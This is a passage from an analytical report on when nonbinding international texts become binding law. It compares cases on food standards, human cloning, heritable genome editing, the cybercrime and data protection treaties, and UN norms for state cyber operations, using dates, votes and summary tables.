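The European Community kept its ban, so in July 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year and Canada against 11.3 million Canadian dollars. The United States put 100 percent duties on Roquefort cheese, foie gras and other products. In 2003 the European Union changed its law and argued that it now complied. A second appeal ended in 2008 without settling whether it did, and according to the WTO (2008), European exports still faced sanctions that November. The United States dropped its duties in 2011, after the European Union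 had opened a quota for hormone-free beef. The ban survived, so the WTO could authorize sanctions against the European Union but could not force it to lift the ban.

The Codex vote also supports Shaffer and Pollack's argument that delegates bargain harder once a voluntary standard counts in trade disputes. Codex normally works by consensus, so a vote decided by a margin of four was unusual. It had another close vote in 2012, when it adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67.

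### Codex and modified foods

In July 2003 Codex adopted principles and guidelines for foods made from modified plants and microorganisms. They call for a safety assessment before a food goes on sale. Assessors examine each food separately, compare it with its conventional counterpart and look for unintended changes, such as a new allergen.

If a country requires this assessment for imported modified maize and an exporter complains to the WTO, the country can cite the Codex texts to have its rule presumed lawful. If it bans the maize without any assessment, the same texts make the ban harder to defend. But a country that requires no assessment breaks no WTO rule. The United States relies largely on voluntary consultations between food companies and its Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Codex texts did not oblige it to change this. Here the reference route limits what importing governments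 may do but puts no safety duty on producers.

The United States, Canada and Argentina used the same WTO agreement to challenge the European Union's slow approval of modified crops. The European Union cited the Cartagena Protocol in its defence, but in 2006 a WTO panel held that it did not have to consider the protocol because the three complainants had not joined it. The panel ruled against the delays and against several national bans that were not based on an adequate risk assessment.

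### Why the United Nations did not agree on a cloning treaty

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. That November UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights without opposition. It declares that states shall not permit reproductive cloning (cloning to produce a baby) because it is contrary to human dignity. The UN General Assembly endorsed the declaration in December 1998.

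France and Germany proposed a treaty in August 2001, after several fertility doctors had announced plans to clone a baby. They wanted it to cover only reproductive cloning, which almost every government opposed. In December the General Assembly created a committee to consider a convention.

The disagreement concerned therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo and destroy it by taking stem cells for research or treatment. The United States, Costa Rica and many Catholic countries wanted to ban both therapeutic and reproductive cloning, and argued that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly approve creating embryos for research. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and others wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each country decide about therapeutic cloning. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.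 A year later governments gave up on the treaty and settled for a declaration, as Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* recounts.

The declaration was no less divisive. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records a committee vote of 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. According to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*, 36 states were absent, so only 44 percent of the UN's members voted for it. Although Germany and France had proposed the treaty together, Germany supported the declaration and France opposed it.

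The declaration calls on states to ban human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Supporters could read this as a total ban, while others could argue that therapeutic cloning is compatible with dignity and therefore permitted. Britain rejected even this wording because therapeutic cloning was legal there and its health secretary, John Reid, thought a ban would harm patients. *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (Times Higher Education, 2005) reports opponents' view that the split vote deprived the text of influence. The split vote also makes the declaration poor evidence of customary law, since the states that voted no had not accepted the rule.

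A narrower treaty was possible, because the Council of Europe had already made one. Its protocol of January 1998 bans any intervention intended to create "a human being genetically identical to another human being". Each country may define "human being" in its own law. The Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean someone who has been born, which left therapeutic cloning outside the ban. The protocol entered into force in March 2001, five months before France and Germany made their proposal at the UN.

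The Council of Europe's members had similar views on reproductive cloning and did not insist on settling whether to ban other human cloning too. At the UN, supporters of a total ban preferred no treaty to one that banned only reproductive cloning. Unlike the forest talks, which failed because governments disagreed about the central rule, the UN cloning talks failed even though governments agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned.

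Britain, Germany and the United States never joined the European protocol, and the United States also has no federal law against reproductive cloning. National courts impose the penalties. The absence of a confirmed human clone is weak evidence that either text worked, since many countries passed their own bans and cloning often causes deaths and deformities in animals.

### Heritable genome editing in 2026

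Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos in a way that a child's descendants could inherit. UNESCO's 1997 declaration names such interventions as a possible violation of human dignity but does not ban them. They are banned by the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and medicine from the same year. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a call by critics of the technique to keep existing bans, counts 29 states that have ratified the convention. The United States, China and Britain have not ratified it.

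*Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* (Bao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that no global treaty deals specifically with genome editing. In 2015 an international summit of scientists called any clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

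The scandal produced no treaty talks. In 2021 the WHO published a nonbinding governance framework that recommends trial registries, ethical oversight and a confidential way to report misconduct. The framework was due for review within three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, an analysis of governance in Africa, found that the WHO had published no assessment by the end of 2025.

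National law has gone much further. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* reports that, of 106 countries surveyed in 2020, 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Japan, which had relied on guidelines, passed a law in July 2026 that bans implanting edited embryos in a human or an animal. Offenders face up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen or both, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Basic research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting.

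The American barrier is less secure. Congress attaches a condition to the FDA's budget that stops the agency from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has to renew this condition regularly, and if it lapsed, the FDA could review such applications without any new law.

Most of these bans do not clearly derive from an international declaration. Some predate CRISPR, the tool that made gene editing cheap. Germany's 1990 ban on heritable genetic changes, for example, came long before it. He Jiankui's experiment explains the timing of the Chinese reforms better than any summit statement.

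South Africa briefly moved the other way in 2024, when its research ethics council issued guidelines that set out a regulated path for researching heritable editing and anticipated that clinical use might follow. Critics read this as permission, and the council withdrew the section in 2025. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* attributes the withdrawal to a procedural failure, because the council had consulted only research ethics committees. A national dialogue in October 2026 reached no decision on whether to allow the technique, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

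Pressure for international rules is growing as the science improves. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing commercial efforts to normalise the practice. Knoepfler's *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026) also calls for a temporary moratorium and cites new work at Columbia University on more precise editing of human embryos. In October *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) described a proposal by Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson for common standards with credible international oversight.

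Governments should give up little by accepting a ban today, because nobody can yet edit embryos reliably. Scientists can test only a sample of an embryo's cells, since testing all of them would destroy it. But governments and experts disagree about what should happen if the technique becomes safe. Some regard heritable editing as wrong in principle, while others would allow it for the rare couples who cannot otherwise have a healthy child. Negotiators would have to choose between a permanent ban and a temporary one, and no international body has a mandate to start drafting a treaty.

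### Dates, holdouts and outcomes

| Nonbinding text | Binding rule | Years between them | Main holdouts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar recommendations (1975) | NIH grant conditions, 1976 | 1.3 | Companies without NIH funding | Partial |
| OECD safety considerations (1986) | European directive on release, 1990 | About 4 | Countries outside the European Community | Partial |
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992), for modified organisms | Cartagena Protocol, in force 2003 | 11.2 | United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia | Partial |
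| UNEP technical guidelines (1995) | Cartagena Protocol, in force 2003 | 7.7 | The same four countries | Partial at most, as the link is unclear |
| Codex hormone limits (1995) and modified food texts (2003) | WTO food safety agreement, in force 1995 | 0 | European Union, on hormones | Partial |
| UNESCO genome declaration (1997), on cloning | No UN treaty | – | Supporters of a total ban, including the United States | None |
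| UN cloning declaration (2005) | None | – | 34 states voted against, including Britain, China and France | None |
| WHO genome editing framework (2021) | None | – | No negotiating mandate | None |

The Codex texts rate as "partial" despite the WTO's power to authorise sanctions, because the duty falls on governments that restrict imports, not on the firms that make the food. The Council of Europe's cloning protocol is not in the table because it did not develop from a declaration. The Council's member governments approved the final text on 6 November 1997, five days before UNESCO adopted the genome declaration.

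## Cyber and data: crime and privacy rules that hardened, state conduct norms that did not

The Council of Europe's nonbinding resolutions on personal data (1973 and 1974) and recommendations on computer crime (1989 and 1995) later became treaties. The eleven norms for state behavior in cyberspace that UN experts agreed on in 2015 remain voluntary. All three efforts dealt with much the same technology and involved many of the same governments, so the different outcomes probably have more to do with whom the rules restrain.

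### From computer crime guidelines to the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights and legal organisation separate from the European Union, recommended in September 1989 that its members follow common guidelines when writing laws on computer crime. The guidelines listed eight acts that every country should punish, including computer fraud, sabotage and unauthorised access, and four more that were optional. A 1995 recommendation dealt with police powers, such as searching computers and intercepting data.

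According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the idea of a treaty already appeared in the study attached to the 1989 recommendation. In November 1996 the Council's crime committee credited the 1989 text with bringing national definitions of computer misuse closer together, but concluded that "only a binding international instrument" could deal effectively with crime on networks that cross borders. It told the drafters to take both recommendations into account and finish by the end of 1999. They needed an extra year, followed by several more meetings. The Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004.

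Suppose someone in Canada breaks into a hospital's computers in France. French police need the connection records from a Canadian internet provider, which may delete them within days. Under the Budapest Convention, the police can ask a 24-hour contact point in Canada to have the provider preserve the records, then send a formal request for the data. Canada can't easily refuse by saying the act is legal there, because the convention requires both countries to make it a crime. A nonbinding recommendation could have brought the two countries' definitions of the crime closer, but it would not have obliged Canada to help.

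Much of the convention's list of crimes comes from the 1989 guidelines. The drafters took illegal interception mainly from the guidelines, followed them in adding computer fraud and forgery, and renamed computer sabotage "system interference". They also widened the offence of unauthorised access, which the guidelines had limited to certain circumstances, to cover any intentional intrusion, though each country may keep a narrower version. Several delegations wanted to ban racist propaganda too, but others objected on free speech grounds, so the drafters left it to a separate protocol, which 38 states have joined.

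The mandate and this borrowing together are good evidence that the recommendations shaped the convention. The convention requires more of governments than the recommendations did, contrary to Raustiala's trade-off. Most of the parties could comply fairly easily, since many already had computer crime laws.

### Who joined and who refused

The United States helped negotiate the convention, though it is not a member of the Council. It signed on the day the convention opened for signature, and the president sent the text to the Senate in November 2003, as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Treaty Document 108-11* (2003) records. The United States ratified in 2006. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* gives an earlier count of 68 ratifications, 20 of them by countries outside the Council. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*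 (2026) lists 82 parties on 2 June 2026 and 13 more countries invited to join, including Kenya, Malaysia and Mexico.

China, Russia, India, Indonesia and Egypt have stayed out of the treaty. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* attributes such refusals to how the treaty was made, because governments want to help write the rules meant for them. This fits India and Indonesia better than Russia, which belonged to the Council during the negotiations. Russia's main objection was to Article 32, which lets police in one country obtain data stored in another with the consent of a person entitled to disclose it, without asking the other country's government.

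National courts punish the criminals, but a government that fails to cooperate faces no penalty under the convention. Later additions have also been slow to take effect. A second protocol, on electronic evidence, opened for signature in May 2022. By June 2026, four states had ratified it, one short of the five needed for it to enter into force, and another 48 had signed without ratifying.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

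Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin drafting one. The United States and the European Union voted against, but Western governments took part in the talks and shaped the text. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia also wanted the treaty to cover "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but the resulting text deals with hacking and fraud. Many of the treaty's offences and police powers closely follow the Budapest Convention.

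The General Assembly adopted the UN Cybercrime Convention by consensus on 24 December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and needs 40 parties to enter into force, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, reports that 72 countries signed in Hanoi, more than expected. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatures and three ratifications on 4 December 2026.

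Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, India and Indonesia signed during 2026. India's and Indonesia's signatures support ICT4Peace's point about having a say. The United States has not signed. Russia, which had asked for the treaty, planned to send it to its parliament by the end of 2026, but with reservations, because it disagrees with parts of the text.

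At the pace of the first 13 months, the treaty would take nearly 15 years to reach 40 ratifications. It will probably get there sooner, since the early pace reflects the time parliaments need to act, and many signatories already have suitable laws. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications, and getting them took more than two and a half years.

Rights groups object mainly to the rules on sharing evidence. Governments must help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, whether or not it involved hacking. A government that imprisons its critics could therefore ask another country for a critic's messages. The treaty has human rights clauses and lets governments refuse requests, but it leaves much of the protection to each country's own law. Security researchers also fear prosecution for testing systems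 without permission.

Large technology companies criticised the draft for similar reasons and stayed away from Hanoi. Their absence has no legal effect, but they hold much of the evidence that police want and can challenge requests in court.

Governments have not settled how the treaty will work. In January 2026 they failed to agree on how far outside groups may take part in the parties' meetings (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). In January 2027 they will consider negotiating a protocol on further crimes, which Propp expects Russia to use to seek more control over online information. The treaty needs 60 parties before they can adopt a protocol, so any such change is years away.

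The UN treaty does not yet count as hardening, because it isn't in force and it drew mainly on another treaty. It does show that governments can still agree on a binding text about computers despite severe hostility between Russia and the West.

### Privacy: the forerunners and the parallel text

Work on privacy began in 1968, when the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked whether existing law protected people against new technology. A study found that it did not. The Council's governments then adopted two resolutions on computerised records, one for companies in 1973 and one for public bodies in 1974. Each country could decide how to apply the principles.

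Here too the treaty was part of the plan. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) states that in 1972, before either resolution existed, the experts drafting them wanted national laws first and a binding agreement afterwards. Governments commissioned the treaty in 1976. By 1979 seven member states had general data protection laws. The resolutions cannot explain all seven, because Sweden passed its law several months before the first resolution.

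A company could avoid national laws by moving its records to a "data haven" with weaker rules, so some governments required a licence to export data. The experts considered letting each country enforce its own standards abroad, but rejected this because people's rights would then have depended on where they lived. They chose common principles instead, and in return the parties would generally let data flow freely to one another. The resulting treaty, Convention 108, opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in October 1985.

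The treaty's basic principles build on the two resolutions, and its definitions generally follow theirs. The drafters replaced the term "electronic data bank" with "automated data file" because the older term had taken on a narrower meaning.

The OECD's *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) are nonbinding and contain principles similar to those in Convention 108, but the similarities do not show that either text produced the other. The OECD adopted its guidelines in September 1980, four months before the convention opened for signature, though the Council's experts had finished their text that April. The two organisations worked side by side, and the OECD, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia all sent observers to the Council's committee, so ideas could pass in both directions.

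The OECD guidelines became binding in some countries through domestic law rather than a treaty, although the OECD had left open the possibility of one. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites them in its preamble, and New Zealand's 1993 act refers to them in its title. The United States accepted the same guidelines but still has no general federal privacy law for companies.

Convention 108 sets no fines, but by 2018 it was the foundation of data protection law in more than 40 European countries, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018). The European Union built on it in a 1995 directive, and since 2018 EU regulators have been able to fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. An American company thus faces penalties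 under rules the United States never accepted, but only for the data it handles in Europe.

### Eleven voluntary norms for states

Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998 with a draft resolution, as Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* recounts. From 2004 the UN convened small groups of government experts. In 2015 a group from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Among other things, states should not:

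- damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids
- attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents
- knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations.

Under the norms, states should also help one another after an attack, protect their own infrastructure and report software flaws responsibly. The norms do not ban espionage. The norm against damaging infrastructure covers only operations "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law", so a government can deny that existing law forbids what it did.

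In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The next group's talks broke down in 2017 over how the law on self-defence and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. In 2018 the General Assembly created two bodies with overlapping tasks: a working group open to every state, which Russia had proposed, and another small expert group, which the United States preferred. Shaffer and Pollack expect rival bodies when powerful states disagree. In 2021, however, both bodies endorsed the same eleven norms.

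A second open working group finished in July 2025. Its members agreed by consensus to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* finds that the Mechanism has inherited both the norms and the old dispute over whether to make them binding. The Mechanism will hold a review conference every five years, but it takes every decision by consensus, so any state can block a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

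Members of the Global Mechanism cannot easily agree even on who may attend. Objecting governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied, and they did not have to give reasons. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of the opening meeting, records that eight states had objected and that talks with the chair did not change their minds.

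### The arguments over a binding treaty

The Global Mechanism's mandate allows it to discuss "additional legally binding obligations". Russia has proposed a UN convention on international information security, and China calls the proposal a very good basis for discussion. In *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), NAIIS, a Russian association that supports the proposal, describes progress toward binding obligations as the Mechanism's most important function.

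Iran made perhaps the best argument for a treaty in the July debate on international law. Its delegate pointed out that governments had just negotiated a cybercrime convention, and argued that they would not have needed one if existing law were enough. Cuba argued that voluntary norms let states avoid responsibility and that no impartial body can establish where an attack came from. It also fears that applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace would let a country answer a cyberattack with military force. China added that technology companies' involvement in wars makes it harder to tell civilians from combatants.

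Western governments reply that international law, including the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, already covers cyber operations. South Korea called existing law sufficient, Ireland called new binding rules premature, and France considered the subject secondary. The French delegate also complained that the strongest supporters of a treaty were breaking existing law, citing Russia's war against Ukraine.

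Western governments support the voluntary norms partly to avoid negotiating a treaty based on the Russian and Chinese idea of "information security", though their delegates did not stress this reason. That idea covers online content as well as attacks on computers, so such a treaty could help to justify censorship.

Some smaller countries want to wait for practical reasons. The three people Kiribati sent to the session also handle the country's cyber defence and legal work. Its delegate recalled that the cybercrime talks had taken nearly all their time for three years, after which "our networks at home were not one day better defended". Brazil took a middle position, saying that existing law applies and that states might later need specific binding rules.

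More than 100 states have now published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations, individually or through regional groups, but they still disagree in important ways. This weakens the argument that existing law is enough. New Zealand, which opposes a new treaty for now, acknowledged that states have not settled when a cyber operation becomes coercive enough to be illegal intervention. Governments therefore still have considerable freedom to act where the law is uncertain.

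### Breaches of the norms

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the experts' report, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and others, including NotPetya. That destructive program spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017 and caused damage the White House estimated at $10 billion. In February 2022, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denies carrying out such attacks.

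These cases are the clearest because they damaged services that civilians depend on. Others are harder to classify. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into US power, water and transport systems, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied it. Gaining access without causing damage may not breach the infrastructure norm. In 2025 China accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time.

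Harmful cyber operations have continued. According to the United Nations transcript of the July session's debate on threats, Romania's delegate said that EU members and their allies had condemned cyber operations by Russian-controlled groups a week earlier. In the same debate, the International Committee of the Red Cross reported that cyber operations in recent wars had cut off power, water and banking and had also affected medical facilities. The Red Cross did not name those responsible and counted independent hackers as well as states, so its evidence shows widespread harm but not how often governments break the norms.

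Some governments do punish state cyberattacks. The European Union has frozen the assets of Russian intelligence officers and others under a 2019 sanctions scheme, and American prosecutors charge such officers under ordinary hacking laws. But Russia does not hand over its officers for trial, and neither sanctions nor charges turn the UN norms into law.

Nobody knows how many attacks the norms prevented. Paul Meyer concludes in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the effort to write norms. The breaches rule out the harmless explanation that there is no treaty because no state gains by breaking the norms and all would follow them anyway.

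### Why rules on states' own operations stayed voluntary

The most obvious explanation is that compliance is hard to verify. Attackers can route an operation through other countries or use criminals as cover. Inspectors can't count cyber weapons as they count missiles, and a government that shows its weapons to an inspector makes them useless. Even a government that knows who attacked it may keep the proof secret to protect its spies.

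But cybercriminals hide too, and that did not prevent a treaty. The Budapest Convention requires governments to pass laws and answer requests, and other governments can easily check whether they do. A lack of inspections doesn't always prevent weapons treaties either. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons from orbit without requiring inspections, because these weapons offered little military advantage.

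States value cyber operations because they are cheap, deniable and useful for spying, sabotage and war. Britain told the July session that "states have the right to exercise cyber capabilities" within the limits of international law. The binding texts on crime and privacy largely preserve this freedom. The Budapest Convention punishes only acts committed "without right", and its explanatory report states that this leaves unaffected lawful government action to protect national security. Convention 108 lets governments make exceptions for state security. Governments therefore accepted duties to restrain criminals, companies and ordinary public offices while protecting their own intelligence work.

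Governments resist giving up cyber operations because of their military value, but Russia and China use these operations heavily and still ask for a treaty. They may expect a treaty to restrict foreign media and technology companies more than their own armed forces. A treaty without inspections would also constrain a government less if it has no free press or independent courts to expose breaches. Both explanations are guesses about motives, but they fit the disagreement over online content.

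Rivalry between states only partly explains why their conduct norms stayed nonbinding. It did not stop the superpowers from agreeing on the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, or halt the UN cybercrime talks during the war in Ukraine. Rivalry matters most when a rule is useful only if rivals take part. France and Canada can catch more criminals by cooperating even if Russia refuses to join them. But a promise not to attack each other's power grids would do little for them, since neither expects the other to attack. It would become valuable only if Russia and China also made the promise and kept it, which the other parties would struggle to verify.

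The three explanations therefore work together. Governments can accept a rule without strict verification when the weapon has little value, and they can harden a rule without their rivals when cooperation among friendly states is worthwhile on its own. Neither condition holds for limits on cyber operations. The case gives mixed support to the theories about hidden breaches. Western governments prefer a nonbinding text, as the loss-avoidance argument implies. Russia and China prefer a treaty, as Abbott and Snidal would expect, though probably for other reasons.

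### Dates, holdouts and outcomes

The crime and privacy texts rate as "partial" because important countries remain outside the treaties and the penalties come from national or EU law.

| Nonbinding text | Binding rule | Years from text to law in force | Main holdouts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime recommendations (1989 and 1995) | Budapest Convention, in force 2004 | 14.8 and 8.8 | Russia, China, India, Indonesia and Egypt | Partial |
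| Data protection resolutions (1973 and 1974) | Convention 108, in force 1985 | 12 and 11 | United States and China | Partial |
| OECD privacy guidelines (1980) | No treaty; Australian law in force 1989 | 8.3 in Australia | United States, for most companies | Partial, by domestic law |
| Eleven norms of state behaviour (2015) | None | – | Western governments oppose a new treaty; Russia and China want one on their own terms | None |

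## Which conditions separate the texts that hardened from those that did not

The space, environment, biotechnology and cyber cases cover 22 nonbinding texts or pairs of texts. Fourteen hardened partially, eight did not harden, and none hardened fully. In the table, the years run from the nonbinding text (the earlier one in a pair) to the adoption of the binding rule, and then to the date it took effect.

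| Nonbinding text | Year | Binding instrument | Years to adoption / to force | Route | Main holdouts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space principles | 1963 | Outer Space Treaty | 3.0 / 3.8 | Treaty | No major space power | Partial |
| Broadcasting principles | 1982 | None | – | – | United States and 12 others | None |
| Remote sensing principles | 1986 | US licence condition | About 6 / about 6 | Domestic | Operators without a US licence | Partial, for data access only |
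| Space nuclear power principles | 1992 | None | – | – | No votes against | None |
| Debris guidelines | 2002, 2007 | French regulations; FCC five-year rule | 9 / 9; 20 / 22 | Domestic | Operators licensed elsewhere | Partial |
| Cairo Guidelines on waste | 1987 | Basel Convention | 1.8 / 4.9 | Treaty | United States | Partial |
| Waste export decision | 1994 | Basel amendment | 1.5 / 25.7 | Treaty, and EU law from 1998 | United States, Canada, Japan, Australia | Partial |
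| Chemicals consent procedure | 1989 | Rotterdam Convention | About 9 / about 15 | Treaty | United States | Partial |
| Forest principles and instrument | 1992, 2007 | None | – | – | India; later the United States | None |
| Ocean fertilisation resolution | 2008 | London Protocol amendment | 5.0 / not in force | Treaty | Most parties have yet to accept | None |
| Asilomar recommendations | 1975 | NIH grant conditions | 1.3 / 1.3 | Domestic | Companies without NIH money | Partial |
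| OECD biotechnology safety text | 1986 | European directive | About 4 / about 4 | Domestic | Countries outside the Community | Partial |
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | 1992 | Cartagena Protocol | 7.6 / 11.2 | Treaty | United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia | Partial |
| UNEP biotechnology guidelines | 1995 | Cartagena Protocol | 4.1 / 7.7 | Treaty | The same four | Partial at most |
| Codex food standards | 1995, 2003 | WTO food safety agreement | 0 / 0 | Reference | European Union, on hormones | Partial |
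| UNESCO genome declaration, on cloning | 1997 | None | – | – | Supporters of a total ban | None |
| UN cloning declaration | 2005 | None | – | – | 34 states voted against | None |
| WHO genome editing framework | 2021 | None | – | – | No mandate | None |
| Computer crime recommendations | 1989, 1995 | Budapest Convention | 12.2 / 14.8 | Treaty | Russia, China, India | Partial |
| Data protection resolutions | 1973, 1974 | Convention 108 | 7.3 / 12.0 | Treaty | United States, China | Partial |
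| OECD privacy guidelines | 1980 | Australian law | 8.2 / 8.3 | Domestic | United States, for most companies | Partial |
| UN cyber norms | 2015 | None | – | – | Major powers disagree | None |

Victor argues that full hardening is rare partly because governments usually agree on commitments first and leave enforcement for later. By the time the parties to the Montreal Protocol designed a procedure for violations, the countries that feared strong enforcement would accept only a weak one. A national regulator can impose fines or refuse licences from the start, but only within its own jurisdiction or market.

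Treaties allow the cleanest comparison, because governments tried to conclude them in both the successful and the unsuccessful cases. Of the twelve efforts, seven produced a treaty or amendment that is now in force, covering space, hazardous waste, waste exports, traded chemicals, modified organisms, computer crime and personal data. The other five, on broadcasting, forests, ocean fertilisation, cloning and state cyber operations, did not. The count excludes space reactors and genome editing, where governments made no sustained push for a treaty.

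### Conditions that look necessary

The Outer Space Treaty is the best evidence that a text needs agreement among the states that hold the technology to become binding. The United States and the Soviet Union had largely settled the treaty before formal talks began. The best counterexample is the waste export ban, which entered into force although the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia opposed it.

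The ban doesn't bind those four countries, but it is still of some use without them. The European Union could stop its own waste exports whatever Canada did. By contrast, a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit would have been worthless without both superpowers. Protection for tropical forests and limits on cyberattacks have the same problem. The cases suggest that holders must agree when a rule would be useless without them, and that otherwise a smaller group can go ahead.

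Broad agreement is not enough to turn a declaration into binding law. No state voted against the principles on nuclear power in space, and almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but neither led to a global treaty. Chatham House's *Influence of soft law grows in international governance* (2021) suggests that soft law can become hard law once its principles are widely accepted and states evidently treat them as legal obligations. The UN cyber norms have had worldwide endorsement since 2021, but governments still call them voluntary. Broad support for a text is weak evidence that it is hardening if its supporters mainly agree that it isn't binding.

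A negotiating mandate preceded all six of the new treaties. The waste export ban needed none, because its supporters could amend an existing treaty. The best supporting case is UNEP's decision on the Cairo Guidelines, which both approved the guidelines and authorised treaty talks. The best counterexample is the UN's cloning committee, which had a mandate to consider a convention but failed to produce one. A mandate therefore looks necessary for a new treaty, but it may not explain much, because governments that agree to start drafting have usually already decided that they want a treaty.

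There is less evidence that deadlines helped texts harden. The Rio summit called for every country to apply the chemicals consent procedure by 2000, but mentioned binding rules only as a possibility. In 1995 UNEP's council set 1997 as the target for a treaty. Negotiators missed it by a few months, and IISD's *Summary report, 9–14 March 1998* (1998), an account of the last round of talks, calls the target somewhat unrealistic. The talks on modified organisms and on computer crime each overran by more than a year. The space treaty had no deadline, and governments finished it about a year after the mandate. A deadline may still keep delegates at work. At the last round of the chemicals talks, in Brussels in March 1998, the chair said there was no time or money for another session before the signing conference, and delegates worked through the evenings and a Saturday to finish.

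### Conditions that speed hardening or widen its reach

Narrow duties helped the chemicals treaty, because a broader treaty would have multiplied the disputes between delegates. In October 1996 some members of the FAO's council wanted to turn the talks into a framework convention on managing chemicals generally, but the council could not agree, so the mandate stayed limited to the consent procedure. IISD describes turning an existing voluntary procedure into law as a "seemingly simple task", but even with this narrow mandate, the final six-day session alone produced more than a hundred working papers. Delegates argued over whether to cover consumer chemicals and ingredients for chemical weapons, and over how the treaty would relate to trade agreements.

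A text does not need a narrow subject to harden quickly. The Outer Space Treaty deals with territory, weapons, liability and astronauts, yet it took less time than any of the narrower treaties on chemicals, crime or data. Governments also do not insist on duties that others can check. The space treaty has no inspections in orbit, and four years after the Basel Convention entered into force, Krueger was still urging better monitoring of its consent procedure.

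Accidents and scandals are most effective at producing binding rules when governments are already negotiating. The waste scandals of 1988 brought dozens more governments into talks that had begun the year before. Without such talks, these events mostly produced more nonbinding texts. The satellite reactor that fell on Canada in 1978 led to the principles on nuclear power in space, and the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 led to the WHO framework. Peter Hough, in a study of the Rotterdam Convention, links the FAO's pesticide code to the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. The code followed within about a year, but governments adopted the convention almost 14 years after the disaster. Governments agreed on the treaties on space, data and computer crime without a disaster to prompt them.

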